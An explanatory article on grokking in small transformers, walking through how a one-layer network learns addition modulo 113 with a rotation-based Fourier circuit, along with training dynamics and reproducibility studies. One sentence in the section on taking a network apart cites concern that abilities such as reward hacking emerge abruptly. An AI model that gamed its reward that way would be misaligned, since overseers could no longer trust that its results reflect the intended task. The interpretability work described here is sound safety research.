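# Grokking and fully reverse-engineered circuits in small transformers

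## Background: small transformers and modular arithmetic

In grokking, a neural network first fits every example in its training data while failing on examples outside it, and only much later, often suddenly, begins to get those right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported the effect in small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained to fill in tables of arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered such a network and found that it adds numbers by rotating points around circles. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count this network among the field's "model organisms", systems that researchers study closely in the hope of learning about others, as biologists do with fruit flies.

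### Addition on a clock

Modular addition, written (a + b) mod P, means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number P, and keeping the remainder. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a clock, where P is 12 and five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda and colleagues chose the prime P = 113. With that P, 100 + 50 gives 150, which leaves a remainder of 37.

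The inputs and answers are all numbers from 0 to P − 1, so every possible problem fits in a table with P rows and P columns, which has 12,769 entries when P = 113. The experimenters pick some entries at random for training and keep the rest for testing. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table, about 3,830 sums, and tested on the remaining sums, roughly 8,940. The test score therefore covers every problem the network has not trained on, whereas in most of machine learning it is an estimate from a sample.

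Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, but the network's version is harder than a person's because each number reaches it as an arbitrary symbol. At the start, 7 is no closer to 8 than to 95, and nothing marks 0 as special. The network therefore cannot distinguish some operations. Multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo a prime p, for example, produces the same table as adding modulo p − 1 if the symbols are suitably renamed. The network must learn any order or wrap-around it represents from which pairs go with which answers.

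### One sum on its way through the network

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, the units of its input, and turns each into a vector, or list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the general structure as an embedding, then a series of layers that each contain an attention step and an MLP step, then an unembedding. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 such layers. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed has one. Its input is always three tokens in the form "a b =", and it gives its answer at the position of the equals sign.

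The number a enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in the place belonging to a. The embedding matrix W_E has 128 rows and 113 columns, and multiplying it by a one-hot vector picks out one column. The embedding is therefore a lookup table that gives each number its own 128 adjustable values. The network then adds a learned vector that marks the position (first, second or third). At this point the vector at the equals sign is the same for every sum, since it contains nothing about a or b.

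Only attention moves information between positions. The network has four attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a score for every position, and a function called the softmax turns the three scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the three vectors, passes it through its own matrices, and adds the result to the vector at the equals sign. If a head gives weight 0.6 to a and 0.4 to b, the average is 0.6 times the vector at a plus 0.4 times the vector at b. In the trained network, the heads give the equals sign almost no weight, between 0.1% and 0.4% on average.

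The MLP (multilayer perceptron) takes only that blended vector as input. Each of its 512 neurons computes a weighted sum of the vector's 128 values and then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second matrix, W_out, maps the 512 results to a vector of 128 values, which the network adds to the one it already had. The unembedding matrix W_U then converts this sum into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit is the prediction. For "100 50 =", the logit for 37 should be the highest.

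In symbols, with small constant terms left out, t_i for the one-hot token at position i, p_i for the position vector and A_i for a head's weight on position i:

```
x_i    = W_E t_i + p_i
y      = x_(=) + sum over heads of  W_O W_V (A_1 x_1 + A_2 x_2 + A_3 x_3)
N      = ReLU(W_in y)
logits = W_U (W_out N + y)
```

Nanda and colleagues found that the last y, which bypasses the MLP, hardly matters in practice. The logits are therefore approximately W_U W_out N, and multiplying W_U by W_out gives a single 113 × 512 table of every neuron's effect on every answer.

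A network needs some nonlinearity, such as the ReLU, to do modular addition. Without one, the logit for each answer would be a number depending on a plus a number depending on b. The logits of the right answers, summed over the whole addition table, would then equal the summed logits of the answers that are one too large, because both sums contain the same terms in a different order. If the right answer always had the highest logit, the first sum would be larger, so the network would have to get some answers wrong.

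### Loss, accuracy and weight decay

The matrices start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a measure of error, usually cross-entropy loss. A softmax converts the 113 logits into probabilities, and the loss on one example is −log of the probability given to the right answer. A network that spread its probability evenly over all answers would have a loss of log 113, about 4.73. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The finished network of Nanda and colleagues has a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which means the wrong answers together get a probability of about one in four million.

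Accuracy, the share of examples on which the right answer has the highest logit, is a cruder measure than the loss. It can stay at 100%, or at the chance level of about 1%, while the loss keeps changing. When a network already gets every training example right, making the weights larger still lowers the loss, because doubling all the logits makes the right answer more probable. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) note this about the matrix W_U in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*.

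Training uses gradient descent. At each step, the program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss on the training data, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, and used the whole training set at every step.

Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step, whatever the data. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999 before applying the gradient update, so a weight that does nothing to lower the loss halves in about 690 steps. Over a long run, weights shrink towards zero unless the gradient keeps restoring them. Among solutions with similar loss, training therefore drifts towards those that work with small weights. Power and colleagues tried a range of adjustments to training on one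 of their tables and found weight decay the most effective, as it needed less than half as much training data as most of the others.

### Two ways to be right

A network can reach perfect training accuracy by storing the training table. It has about 227,000 parameters, more than enough to store about 3,830 sums. Such a network would answer 37 for 100 and 50 because some combination of its neurons raises the logit for 37 on that pair. The same neurons would not help with 101 and 49, even though the answer is also 37. Each additional training example would need its own adjustments to the weights. It is less clear how the weights do this in detail, and Nanda and Lieberum say they do not understand how their network implements memorisation.

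The other way is to compute the sum, using one procedure that works for all pairs. The weights it needs do not grow with the number of examples.

A network that stores the training answers and one that computes the sums both give the right answer the highest logit on all 3,830 training pairs, and the training loss depends only on those pairs. They differ on the withheld pairs, where computing gets every answer right and pure storage does no better than chance. A stored table combined with the rule a + b = b + a would fall in between, solving about 30% of the withheld sums, those whose mirror image is in the training set.

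The difference can also show in the weights. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on a simpler task, in which the input is thirty random 1s and 0s and the right output depends only on whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. While the network was memorising its 1,200 training strings, it had large weights on all thirty inputs. Once it also solved new strings, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk almost to nothing. The experimenters knew beforehand what a general solution to this task should look like, but for modular addition it was not obvious what to look for.

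### Circles and waves

One way to compute the sum is by rotation, as on a clock face. Each hour is 30 degrees, so eight o'clock is 240 degrees clockwise from the top. Adding five hours turns the hand another 150 degrees, to 390, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. Because a full turn leaves the direction unchanged, no separate step is needed to find the remainder. In general, the number n corresponds to the angle 2πn/P, where 2π is a full turn, and to the point on a circle of radius 1 with coordinates cos(2πn/P) and sin(2πn/P). Adding b rotates this point by 2πb/P.

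The numbers can also go round the circle more than once. If w_k = 2πk/P, the point (cos(w_k n), sin(w_k n)) makes k full turns as n runs through the P numbers, and k is its frequency. Plotted against n, each coordinate is a wave with k crests. Because 113 is prime, the 113 numbers land on 113 different points for every k from 1 to 112, but their order around the circle depends on k. When k = 2, for example, 57 comes right after 0, because twice 57 is 114, which is 1 more than 113.

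The discrete Fourier transform rests on the fact that one can build any function on P points out of such waves. For P = 113 and any list of values f(0), …, f(112),

f(n) = c + the sum over k = 1, …, 56 of [α_k cos(w_k n) + β_k sin(w_k n)].

The frequencies stop at 56 because frequency 113 − k gives the same waves as k, up to a sign. One constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines give 113 coefficients for 113 values, and the transform loses no information. Nanda and Lieberum describe it as a change of basis, meaning a different set of axes for the same data.

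Every function has such an expansion, so we learn little from finding waves in a network unless we also count how many are needed. A function that cycles regularly, say seven times over the range, needs only the waves at k = 7. A single spike, 1 at n = 5 and 0 everywhere else, needs all 56 frequencies, each with the same strength of 2/113. An arbitrary stored table resembles a sum of many spikes, so its expansion tends to spread over all the frequencies.

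This gives the experimenter something to test, because a network for modular addition contains many functions on P points. Each of the 128 rows of the embedding matrix is such a function because it assigns a value to every number from 0 to 112. The network therefore doesn't need to calculate a cosine, since it can store the 113 values it requires as easily as any others. A neuron's output or a logit depends on both a and b, so its building blocks are products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

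### Taking a network apart

Mechanistic interpretability explains what a network does by working out the computation its weights perform. Elhage and colleagues compare it to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: dividing the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. They complain that researchers have too often treated hypotheses as if they had already been tested.

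Researchers who reverse-engineer a network hope to find a circuit. In *Zoom In*, a study of an image classifier, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph of a neural network", meaning a set of internal features and the weights that connect them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that the subgraph should be the smallest one responsible for a given task. In practice, people use the word for the part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable computation, which need not consist of separate neurons. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats memorising and generalising as two families of circuits inside the same modular-addition network, and points out that many different circuits can implement one algorithm.

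Some researchers studied networks this small because of concerns about AI safety. Nanda and colleagues worried about abilities that appear abruptly, such as reward hacking, which earlier work had seen emerge when models grew by as little as 30%. They wanted measures that would change before such abilities appeared. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering a model's computations might expose harmful behaviour before users encountered it, and thought it best to test whether this was possible on the simplest transformers first.

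Researchers rely heavily on ablation to test a proposed circuit. They remove or replace part of the network's computation and see what changes. The simplest form sets the part's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice and need not be neutral for the rest of the network, so a drop in performance may partly reflect the strange input that later parts receive. Common alternatives replace the part's output with its average (mean ablation) or with its output on some other input (resample ablation).

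The choice between ablating with zeros and ablating with averages can change the loss without changing the conclusion. When Nanda and colleagues ablated the path around the MLP, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ with zeros and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ with averages. Accuracy stayed the same in both cases, so they ignored that path. They also wrote the logits as a sum of waves in a and b, set chosen frequencies to zero, and measured the loss again. If deleting a frequency ruins the answers, the network depends on it. Deleting all the other frequencies shows whether the chosen ones are enough.

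## Grokking: generalisation long after memorisation

Experimenters identify grokking by comparing the step at which training accuracy gets close to perfect with the later step at which test accuracy, measured on withheld data, does the same. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, required only that the gap between these steps be "non-trivial", and accepted gradual as well as sudden improvements. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, set the thresholds at 99% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy, and found gaps of 100 to more than 100,000 steps.

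Nanda and colleagues define grokking more strictly. The test loss must first get worse while the training loss improves, and must later improve suddenly.

### The discovery

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, researchers at OpenAI, wanted to know how many sums a language model had to see before it could add any two numbers. Their models memorised the sums they saw and failed on new ones. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), the two then accidentally left some of the experiments running for days instead of hours.

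The study that followed, by Power and colleagues, covered about a dozen operations. Most combine two numbers modulo 97, and the others combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The 120 possible permutations form the group S5. Applying one after another always gives a permutation in the same group, so the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The network was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters outside the embeddings, small enough to train quickly on a single GPU.

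Their best-known run is on division modulo 97, where x/y means the number that gives x when multiplied by y. (One divided by two is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1.) The table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 1,000. The network showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and its test accuracy came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell, so the run meets the strict definition too.

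A thousandfold delay is unusual. The experimenters trained without weight decay and for ten times as long as usual to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer network, trained with weight decay, had memorised its sums by about step 1,400 and generalised at around step 10,000.

### How the delay depends on data

Power and colleagues measured how long their network took to reach 99% test accuracy on S5 with different amounts of training data. When the training set was between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point, or 144 entries, raised the median time by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points makes the time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed and, if anything, fell.

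Training on less data usually makes a network less accurate, but here the final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training-set sizes. Networks with less data took longer to reach it. With larger training sets, test accuracy rose with little or no delay after training accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues found limits on both sides when they varied the modulus and the share of the table used for training:

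| Modulus | Share of table | Training sums | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | about 840 | no generalisation at the usual weight decay; grokking at five times as much |
| 113 | 10–20% | about 1,280–2,550 | no generalisation in 40,000 steps |
| 113 | 30–50% | about 3,830–6,380 | grokking |
| 113 | 60–90% | about 7,660–11,490 | generalisation without a delay |
| 401 | 5–10% | about 8,040–16,080 | no generalisation |
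| 401 | 20–30% | about 32,160–48,240 | generalisation without a delay |

Grokking therefore occurs only with an intermediate amount of data. That range depends on more than the number of examples, since 16,080 sums modulo 401 were too few, although the whole table for modulus 113 has only 12,769. The experimenters never found grokking for modulus 401, but they did not test training sets between 10% and 20% of the table, where it may occur.

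Kataria fitted a formula for the time to generalise, using 297 successful runs of a simpler network, an MLP with two hidden layers, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The time was roughly proportional to D^(−2.04), where D is the share of the table used for training. Doubling the data thus cut the wait about fourfold, while doubling the network's width cut it only by a factor of 1.2. Under this formula, going from 30% of the table to 29% would lengthen the wait by just 7%, far less than the 40–50% on S5. The figures may differ because the networks and tasks do. Kataria's runs also used between 30% and 97% of the table, and a curve fitted over such a wide range can easily miss a steep rise near the minimum.

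Generalisation also depends on the operation. Operations that give the same answer when the inputs are swapped, such as x + y, tended to need less training data than similar operations where order matters, such as x − y. Power and colleagues suggest this is partly because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs. The networks even learned a rule that switched between division and subtraction depending on whether y was odd. On x³ + xy² + y, however, they memorised the training data but did not generalise within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

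### Double descent

In double descent, test error falls, rises as a model begins to overfit, and then falls again. The usual version compares trained models of increasing size, and the error peaks near the size at which a model is just large enough to fit its training data. Double descent can also happen during a single training run, as *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) shows in image classifiers trained with 20% of the labels wrong.

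The division run's loss also shows double descent, but its accuracy on new examples stayed near chance until one large improvement, whereas a model in ordinary double descent already does fairly well on new examples before it gets worse. The improvement also came long after the network had fitted its training data, which is why Power and colleagues considered grokking a separate phenomenon.

In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) suppose that a network learns several patterns at different speeds: a quick rule of thumb that generalises well, a somewhat slower pattern that overfits, and a slow pattern that generalises well and that training eventually favours. The result is double descent if the rule of thumb covers many cases. If it covers almost none, test accuracy stays near chance until the slow pattern takes over, which is grokking.

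They found such a rule of thumb when they repeated the division run. Early in training, the network learns that zero divided by anything is zero, and test accuracy briefly rises above chance. Accuracy then falls again, and the network does worse than chance on the remaining problems. Zero is the dividend in only about 1% of the table, so the rise is easy to overlook.

Davies and colleagues also predicted that grokking should appear across model sizes, as double descent does. They trained transformers of different widths on division for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, the test loss fell, rose sharply around the point where the networks could fit the training set, and fell again, with test accuracy lagging behind training accuracy. This is better evidence than the curves from their mathematical model, because they could choose that model's settings to produce either shape, whereas the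 experiment could have contradicted their prediction. The result makes it plausible that grokking is an extreme form of double descent. The separate name is still useful for runs in which a network shows almost no sign of generalising for most of training.

### Emergent abilities and sudden drops in loss

People also compare grokking to emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. An example is the ability to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Researchers usually identify emergent abilities by comparing separately trained models of different sizes, whether or not the weaker ones had fitted their training data. Grokking happens within one network as it trains on the same examples. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) nevertheless proposes a common explanation for all three,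 competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise.

Grokking requires a delay between memorisation and generalisation, not just a sudden improvement during training. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and drew new random pairs at every step. With 10 billion possible pairs, the network almost never saw the same one twice. The loss fell in several abrupt drops as the network learned different digits of the answer. But training loss and test loss fell together, because the network had no opportunity to memorise.

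When they limited the same task to 700 fixed examples, grokking came back. The training loss fell first, while the test loss stayed high and dropped suddenly later. They got the same contrast on two other tasks: continuing a stretch of random symbols that had already occurred earlier in the sequence, and picking out the only number of 10 or more from a list. Both tasks showed a sudden drop with no gap between training and test loss when the data was fresh, and grokking when the model was trained on 512 fixed examples.

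In these experiments, the network improved suddenly even with unlimited data, so the suddenness seems to come from how it learns the task. The gap between training and test performance appeared only when the network saw the same limited set of examples repeatedly.

### Grokking in other kinds of model

Communications of the ACM reported that researchers had not seen grokking in deep networks trained on large, widely used image datasets when they measured it with standard test sets. Some much simpler models do grok, at least under the looser definition.

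Miller and colleagues found grokking in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a new case from its similarity to known ones. Training a Gaussian process adjusts only a few settings, such as how quickly similarity fades with distance. In one experiment, the right answer depended on three digits, and they added 37 random numbers that the model had to learn to ignore. Accuracy on new cases caught up with training accuracy only after a delay. When they removed the part of the training objective that penalises complexity, the models did not grok.

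They also produced the effect in linear regression, but with a contrived setup. The model had two training points and four inputs, x, x², x³ and sin(100x), of which only x mattered. The starting weights were 0.9 on each of the irrelevant inputs and 0.0005 on x. Training accuracy was well above test accuracy from about step 20 to step 1,000. Test accuracy caught up by about step 2,000, although it did not always reach 100%.

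A linear model also gives the clearest case of a delay that shows in accuracy and not in the loss. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear "student" to reproduce the outputs of a linear "teacher" on random inputs. They counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a small threshold ε. The training examples happen to vary more along some directions of the input space than along others. If ν is the amount of variation along one direction, η the learning rate and t the time, then approximately

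```
training loss = average over directions of  ν · exp(−4ηνt)
test loss     = average over directions of      exp(−4ηνt)
```

The student's mistakes along a direction where ν is small hardly affect the training loss, so training corrects them slowly. The same mistakes count in full towards the test loss, because new examples vary equally in all directions. The test loss therefore lags behind the training loss. With nine inputs for every ten training examples, the formulas give a test loss of about 380 times the training loss late in training.

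Both losses fall smoothly. Training accuracy shoots up when the training loss gets small enough compared with ε, and test accuracy does the same when the test loss gets there, which can be much later. Nothing in the student changes at that moment. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artefact of how they define accuracy, with no transition from memorising to understanding. (If there are more inputs than training examples, some directions have ν = 0. The student then never corrects its mistakes along them, and without weight decay it never generalises fully.)

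This explanation does not apply to the arithmetic networks. The linear student's test loss falls from the start, at least without weight decay, but in the division run the test loss rose for about 100,000 steps before falling. In Nanda and colleagues' network, it stayed high for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly. A threshold on accuracy cannot produce either pattern in the loss. The strict definition requires the test loss to get worse first, so it excludes the linear student and includes the arithmetic networks, which is a good reason to prefer it.

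### How often it happens

Power and colleagues ran most of their settings with three random seeds, which fix the random choices in a run, such as which examples go into the training set. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, used up to 300 seeds per setting, which was practical because the network was a transformer with only 11,856 parameters. The main task was addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 possible sums used for training. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and zero with 1.0.

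Ootani then repeated runs with the same seeds and changed only the order in which the processor added numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so a different order can alter the last digits. Switching from one processor thread to four changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. Of these, 28 began to grok and 21 stopped, so the total number that grokked rose only from 74 to 81. One seed went from 80% test accuracy to zero. Moving from an ordinary processor to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, although the totals were 86 and 85.

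Anyone who compared a single run on each machine could thus have concluded that the GPU prevents grokking, or that it causes it. Ootani reports nearly making such mistakes. In early runs, the GPU seemed to suppress grokking and the number of threads seemed to affect how often it occurred, but both effects disappeared in comparisons across many seeds. The network also seemed to lack the capacity for another task, (ab + cd) modulo 10, after all ten runs on about 8% of the table failed, but it learned the task almost perfectly from 40%.

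It is less clear how much of this concerns grokking in the strict sense. The delays were short, with training accuracy only a little ahead of test accuracy during the transition. Ootani also counted a run as grokked if its test accuracy ever reached 70%, which is a low threshold for this task. If the 80 training sums are a random selection, a network that memorised them and learned only that a + b = b + a would get about 73% of the other sums right on average. With a threshold of 80%, the share of runs that count as grokked at the best weight decay falls from 90% to 70%. The study therefore mainly measures whether a very small network generalises at all from 80 examples, and that does seem to depend on rounding errors in a sizeable minority of runs.

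Larger networks have been more dependable. Nanda and colleagues' main network grokked with all five seeds, although at different times. Of Kataria's 356 completed runs, 297 passed 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps, including some with hardly any delay. Kataria also repeated ten of the settings with five seeds each. The time to generalise typically varied by about 8% between seeds, and by 18% in a setting close to the boundary where networks stop generalising.

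Generalisation may also be temporary. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports that test accuracy fell again across seeds, though at different steps, when training continued long after grokking. Whether a run counts as a success can therefore depend on when training stops.

A single run is reasonable evidence that a network can grok under given conditions, but weak evidence that a network cannot grok or that a change in the set-up made the difference. This is especially true near the minimum amount of data, where delays are longest. For example, Power and colleagues' networks never learned some operations, but each operation was tried with three seeds and 100,000 steps for each amount of data, and the famous division run had barely begun to generalise by step 100,000.

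## The Fourier addition circuit, step by step

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the one-layer transformer described earlier, which they trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113 with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. To keep the network simple, they left out LayerNorm, an operation that most transformers use to rescale vectors.

The trained network adds by rotation, using five frequencies in parallel. Nanda and colleagues call this method "Fourier multiplication", and later papers call it the "clock" algorithm.

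### The algorithm

For each frequency k that the network uses (its key frequencies), the numbers a and b sit on the circle at the angles θ = w_k a and φ = w_k b, where w_k is 2πk/P as before. The circuit starts from the cosines and sines of these two angles and combines them using the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ
sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ
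```

Since θ + φ is w_k(a+b), these are the coordinates of a's point after a rotation by b's angle. The circuit then gives every possible answer c a score:

```
cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c)
```

This amounts to rotating the point back by c's angle. If c is the right answer, the point returns to where the number 0 sits, and its cosine is 1, the maximum. Any other c leaves the point elsewhere on the circle, where its cosine is lower. The circuit then adds the scores for all the key frequencies to get the logit for c.

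Most of this is easy for a neural network. The embedding can store the waves in a and b. Since cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) do not depend on the input, the weights can store them, and the scoring is an ordinary weighted sum. Nanda told AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, that the hard part is multiplying the waves in a by the waves in b. Both factors change with the input, so a weighted sum cannot multiply them.

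### A worked example

Take P = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. At k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn (about 51.4 degrees) beyond the one before. The number 3 therefore sits at 154 degrees and 6 at 309 degrees. With w for w_1, the embedding supplies

```
cos(3w) = −0.901    sin(3w) =  0.434
cos(6w) =  0.623    sin(6w) = −0.782
```

and the identities give

```
cos(9w) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22
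sin(9w) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) =  0.97
```

That point is at 103 degrees, the position of 2. The rotation went past a full turn, which has the same effect as taking the remainder.

To score the answer 2, the circuit multiplies these coordinates by those of 2, which are the same, and gets 0.22² + 0.97², or 1 up to rounding. For the answer 3 it gets (−0.22)(−0.90) + (0.97)(0.43), which is about 0.62. The full set of scores is:

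| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

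With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the two answers next to it score 0.62. With k = 2 alone, those two score badly, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 5 and 6. Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency, so summing the scores over more frequencies widens its lead. With two frequencies, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 0.40. With all three, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

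The same happens for any prime P above 2. If the circuit used all (P − 1)/2 frequencies with equal weight, the right answer would score (P − 1)/2 and every other answer −0.5. This is the spike from the background section, which contains every frequency at equal strength.

### Why one frequency is too weak

With P = 113, the closest wrong answers at a single frequency are only 1/113 of a turn, or about 3.2 degrees, from the right answer. They score cos(2π/113), or 0.9985, which leaves a margin of about 0.0015. Changing k does not change this margin, only which wrong answers are closest. At k = 14, for example, they are the answers 8 too high or 8 too low, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to 112/113, which is 1/113 short of a full turn.

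With only one frequency, the right answer would still have the highest logit, so the network could have perfect accuracy. But training reduces the loss, which depends on how far that logit is above the others. To reach the finished network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the network would have to multiply its single wave by about 10,000. This would take large weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking.

Several frequencies together do much better than one, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. Nanda and colleagues give the example of answers 8 away from the right one, which score 0.998 on the wave with k = 14 but −0.990 on the wave with k = 35. Answers 16 away score well on both waves, at 0.994 and 0.961, but well below zero on the wave with k = 52.

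The network's five key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weights, the right answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, still those 16 away from the right one, would score 2.59. The margin would be 2.41, compared with 0.0015 with a single frequency, so multiplying each wave by about 7 would be enough to reach the same loss.

The choice of frequencies does not need to be clever. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, consider m frequencies drawn at random, all with equal weight, for addition modulo n. They prove that the right answer beats every rival by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

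```
m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]
```

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.86, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 0.4. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring n, from 113 to 12,769, raises it from four to eight. Networks can also learn to rely on a single frequency, but McCracken and colleagues found this rarely, and only with training settings at the edge of the range they searched.

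### The circuit in the weights

Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence that their network uses this method: periodic patterns throughout the network, the weights that produce the logits, the behaviour of individual neurons, and ablations.

The periodic patterns begin in the embedding matrix W_E. Nanda and colleagues wrote each of its rows as a sum of waves and added up the strength of each frequency over all the rows. Only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable strength. Five of them are the key frequencies, and later parts of the network make no significant use of the sixth. This pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, because a random matrix has its strength spread over all the frequencies. Nanda (2024) points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that this network's embedding looked nothing like this before training.

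The same few frequencies turn up further on. One attention head's weights rise and fall with frequency 35 as a and b vary, and the first neuron's output does so with frequency 42. These patterns show that the network works with waves, but not how it combines them. (Some other networks have similar circular embeddings and combine them differently, by the "pizza" algorithm.)

**Attention.** The heads do part of the multiplication. Since they almost ignore the equals sign, each head splits its attention between a and b. If A₁ is the weight on a, the weight on b is about 1 − A₁. Nanda and colleagues found that every head follows a formula with a single frequency:

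```
A₁ ≈ 0.5 + α [cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)] + β [sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b)]
```

The frequencies for the four heads are 35, 42, 52 and 42, and α is between 0.26 and 0.29 in magnitude. The formula explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in the attention weights across the 12,769 pairs.

A head uses these weights to average what it takes from a and from b, which also consists of waves. Ignoring the smaller β term, the average of the two cosines is

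```
A₁ cos(w_k a) + (1 − A₁) cos(w_k b)
   = ½ [cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b)] + α [cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)]²
```

Multiplying out the square gives a term with cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b), one of the products in the angle-addition identities. The head can multiply because both its attention weights and the values it averages depend on the input.

Two of the heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have frequency 42 but opposite signs, so when one gives more weight to a, the other gives more to b by about the same amount. Their output matrices are almost identical, so the variation cancels, and together they pass on a plain sum of the embeddings of a and b at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay kept the embeddings small and that these heads make up for it.

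The softmax that produces the attention weights is nonlinear, but the network mostly uses a range where it is close to linear, so the nonlinearity doesn't undermine this account. Replacing the softmax with the best-fitting line lowered the loss slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

Another path carries the vector at the equals sign around the attention heads. This vector is the same for every sum, so it can only give the neurons a constant offset. Removing the offset raises the loss to 19.1, far above the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the answers. Removing the heads raises it to 24.3.

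**Neurons.** The heads supply products at only two of the five frequencies, so the products at the other three must come mainly from the MLP. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's output with a formula that uses one key frequency. As Nanda explained to AXRP, the formula has nine terms: a constant, the sine and cosine for a, the same for b, and the four products of a sine or cosine for a with a sine or cosine for b. The formula explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%).

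The neurons thus fall into groups, one for each key frequency. The group for k = 14 has 44 neurons, and their weights to the logits also consist almost entirely of waves with k = 14. The network therefore processes the five frequencies largely separately until it adds up their scores. The fits describe the neurons' outputs but do not explain how the ReLU turns weighted sums into products.

**Readout.** The clearest evidence comes from the 113 × 512 matrix that connects the neurons to the logits, W_L = W_U W_out. If the circuit is what Nanda and colleagues believe, the matrix should need only ten patterns across the answers, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency:

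```
W_L ≈ sum over the five k of  cos(w_k c) u_k + sin(w_k c) v_k
```

u_k and v_k are each a fixed list of 512 weights, one per neuron. The remainder from this approximation is less than 0.55% of the matrix's overall size. A matrix of this shape can have up to 113 independent patterns, and this one has about ten.

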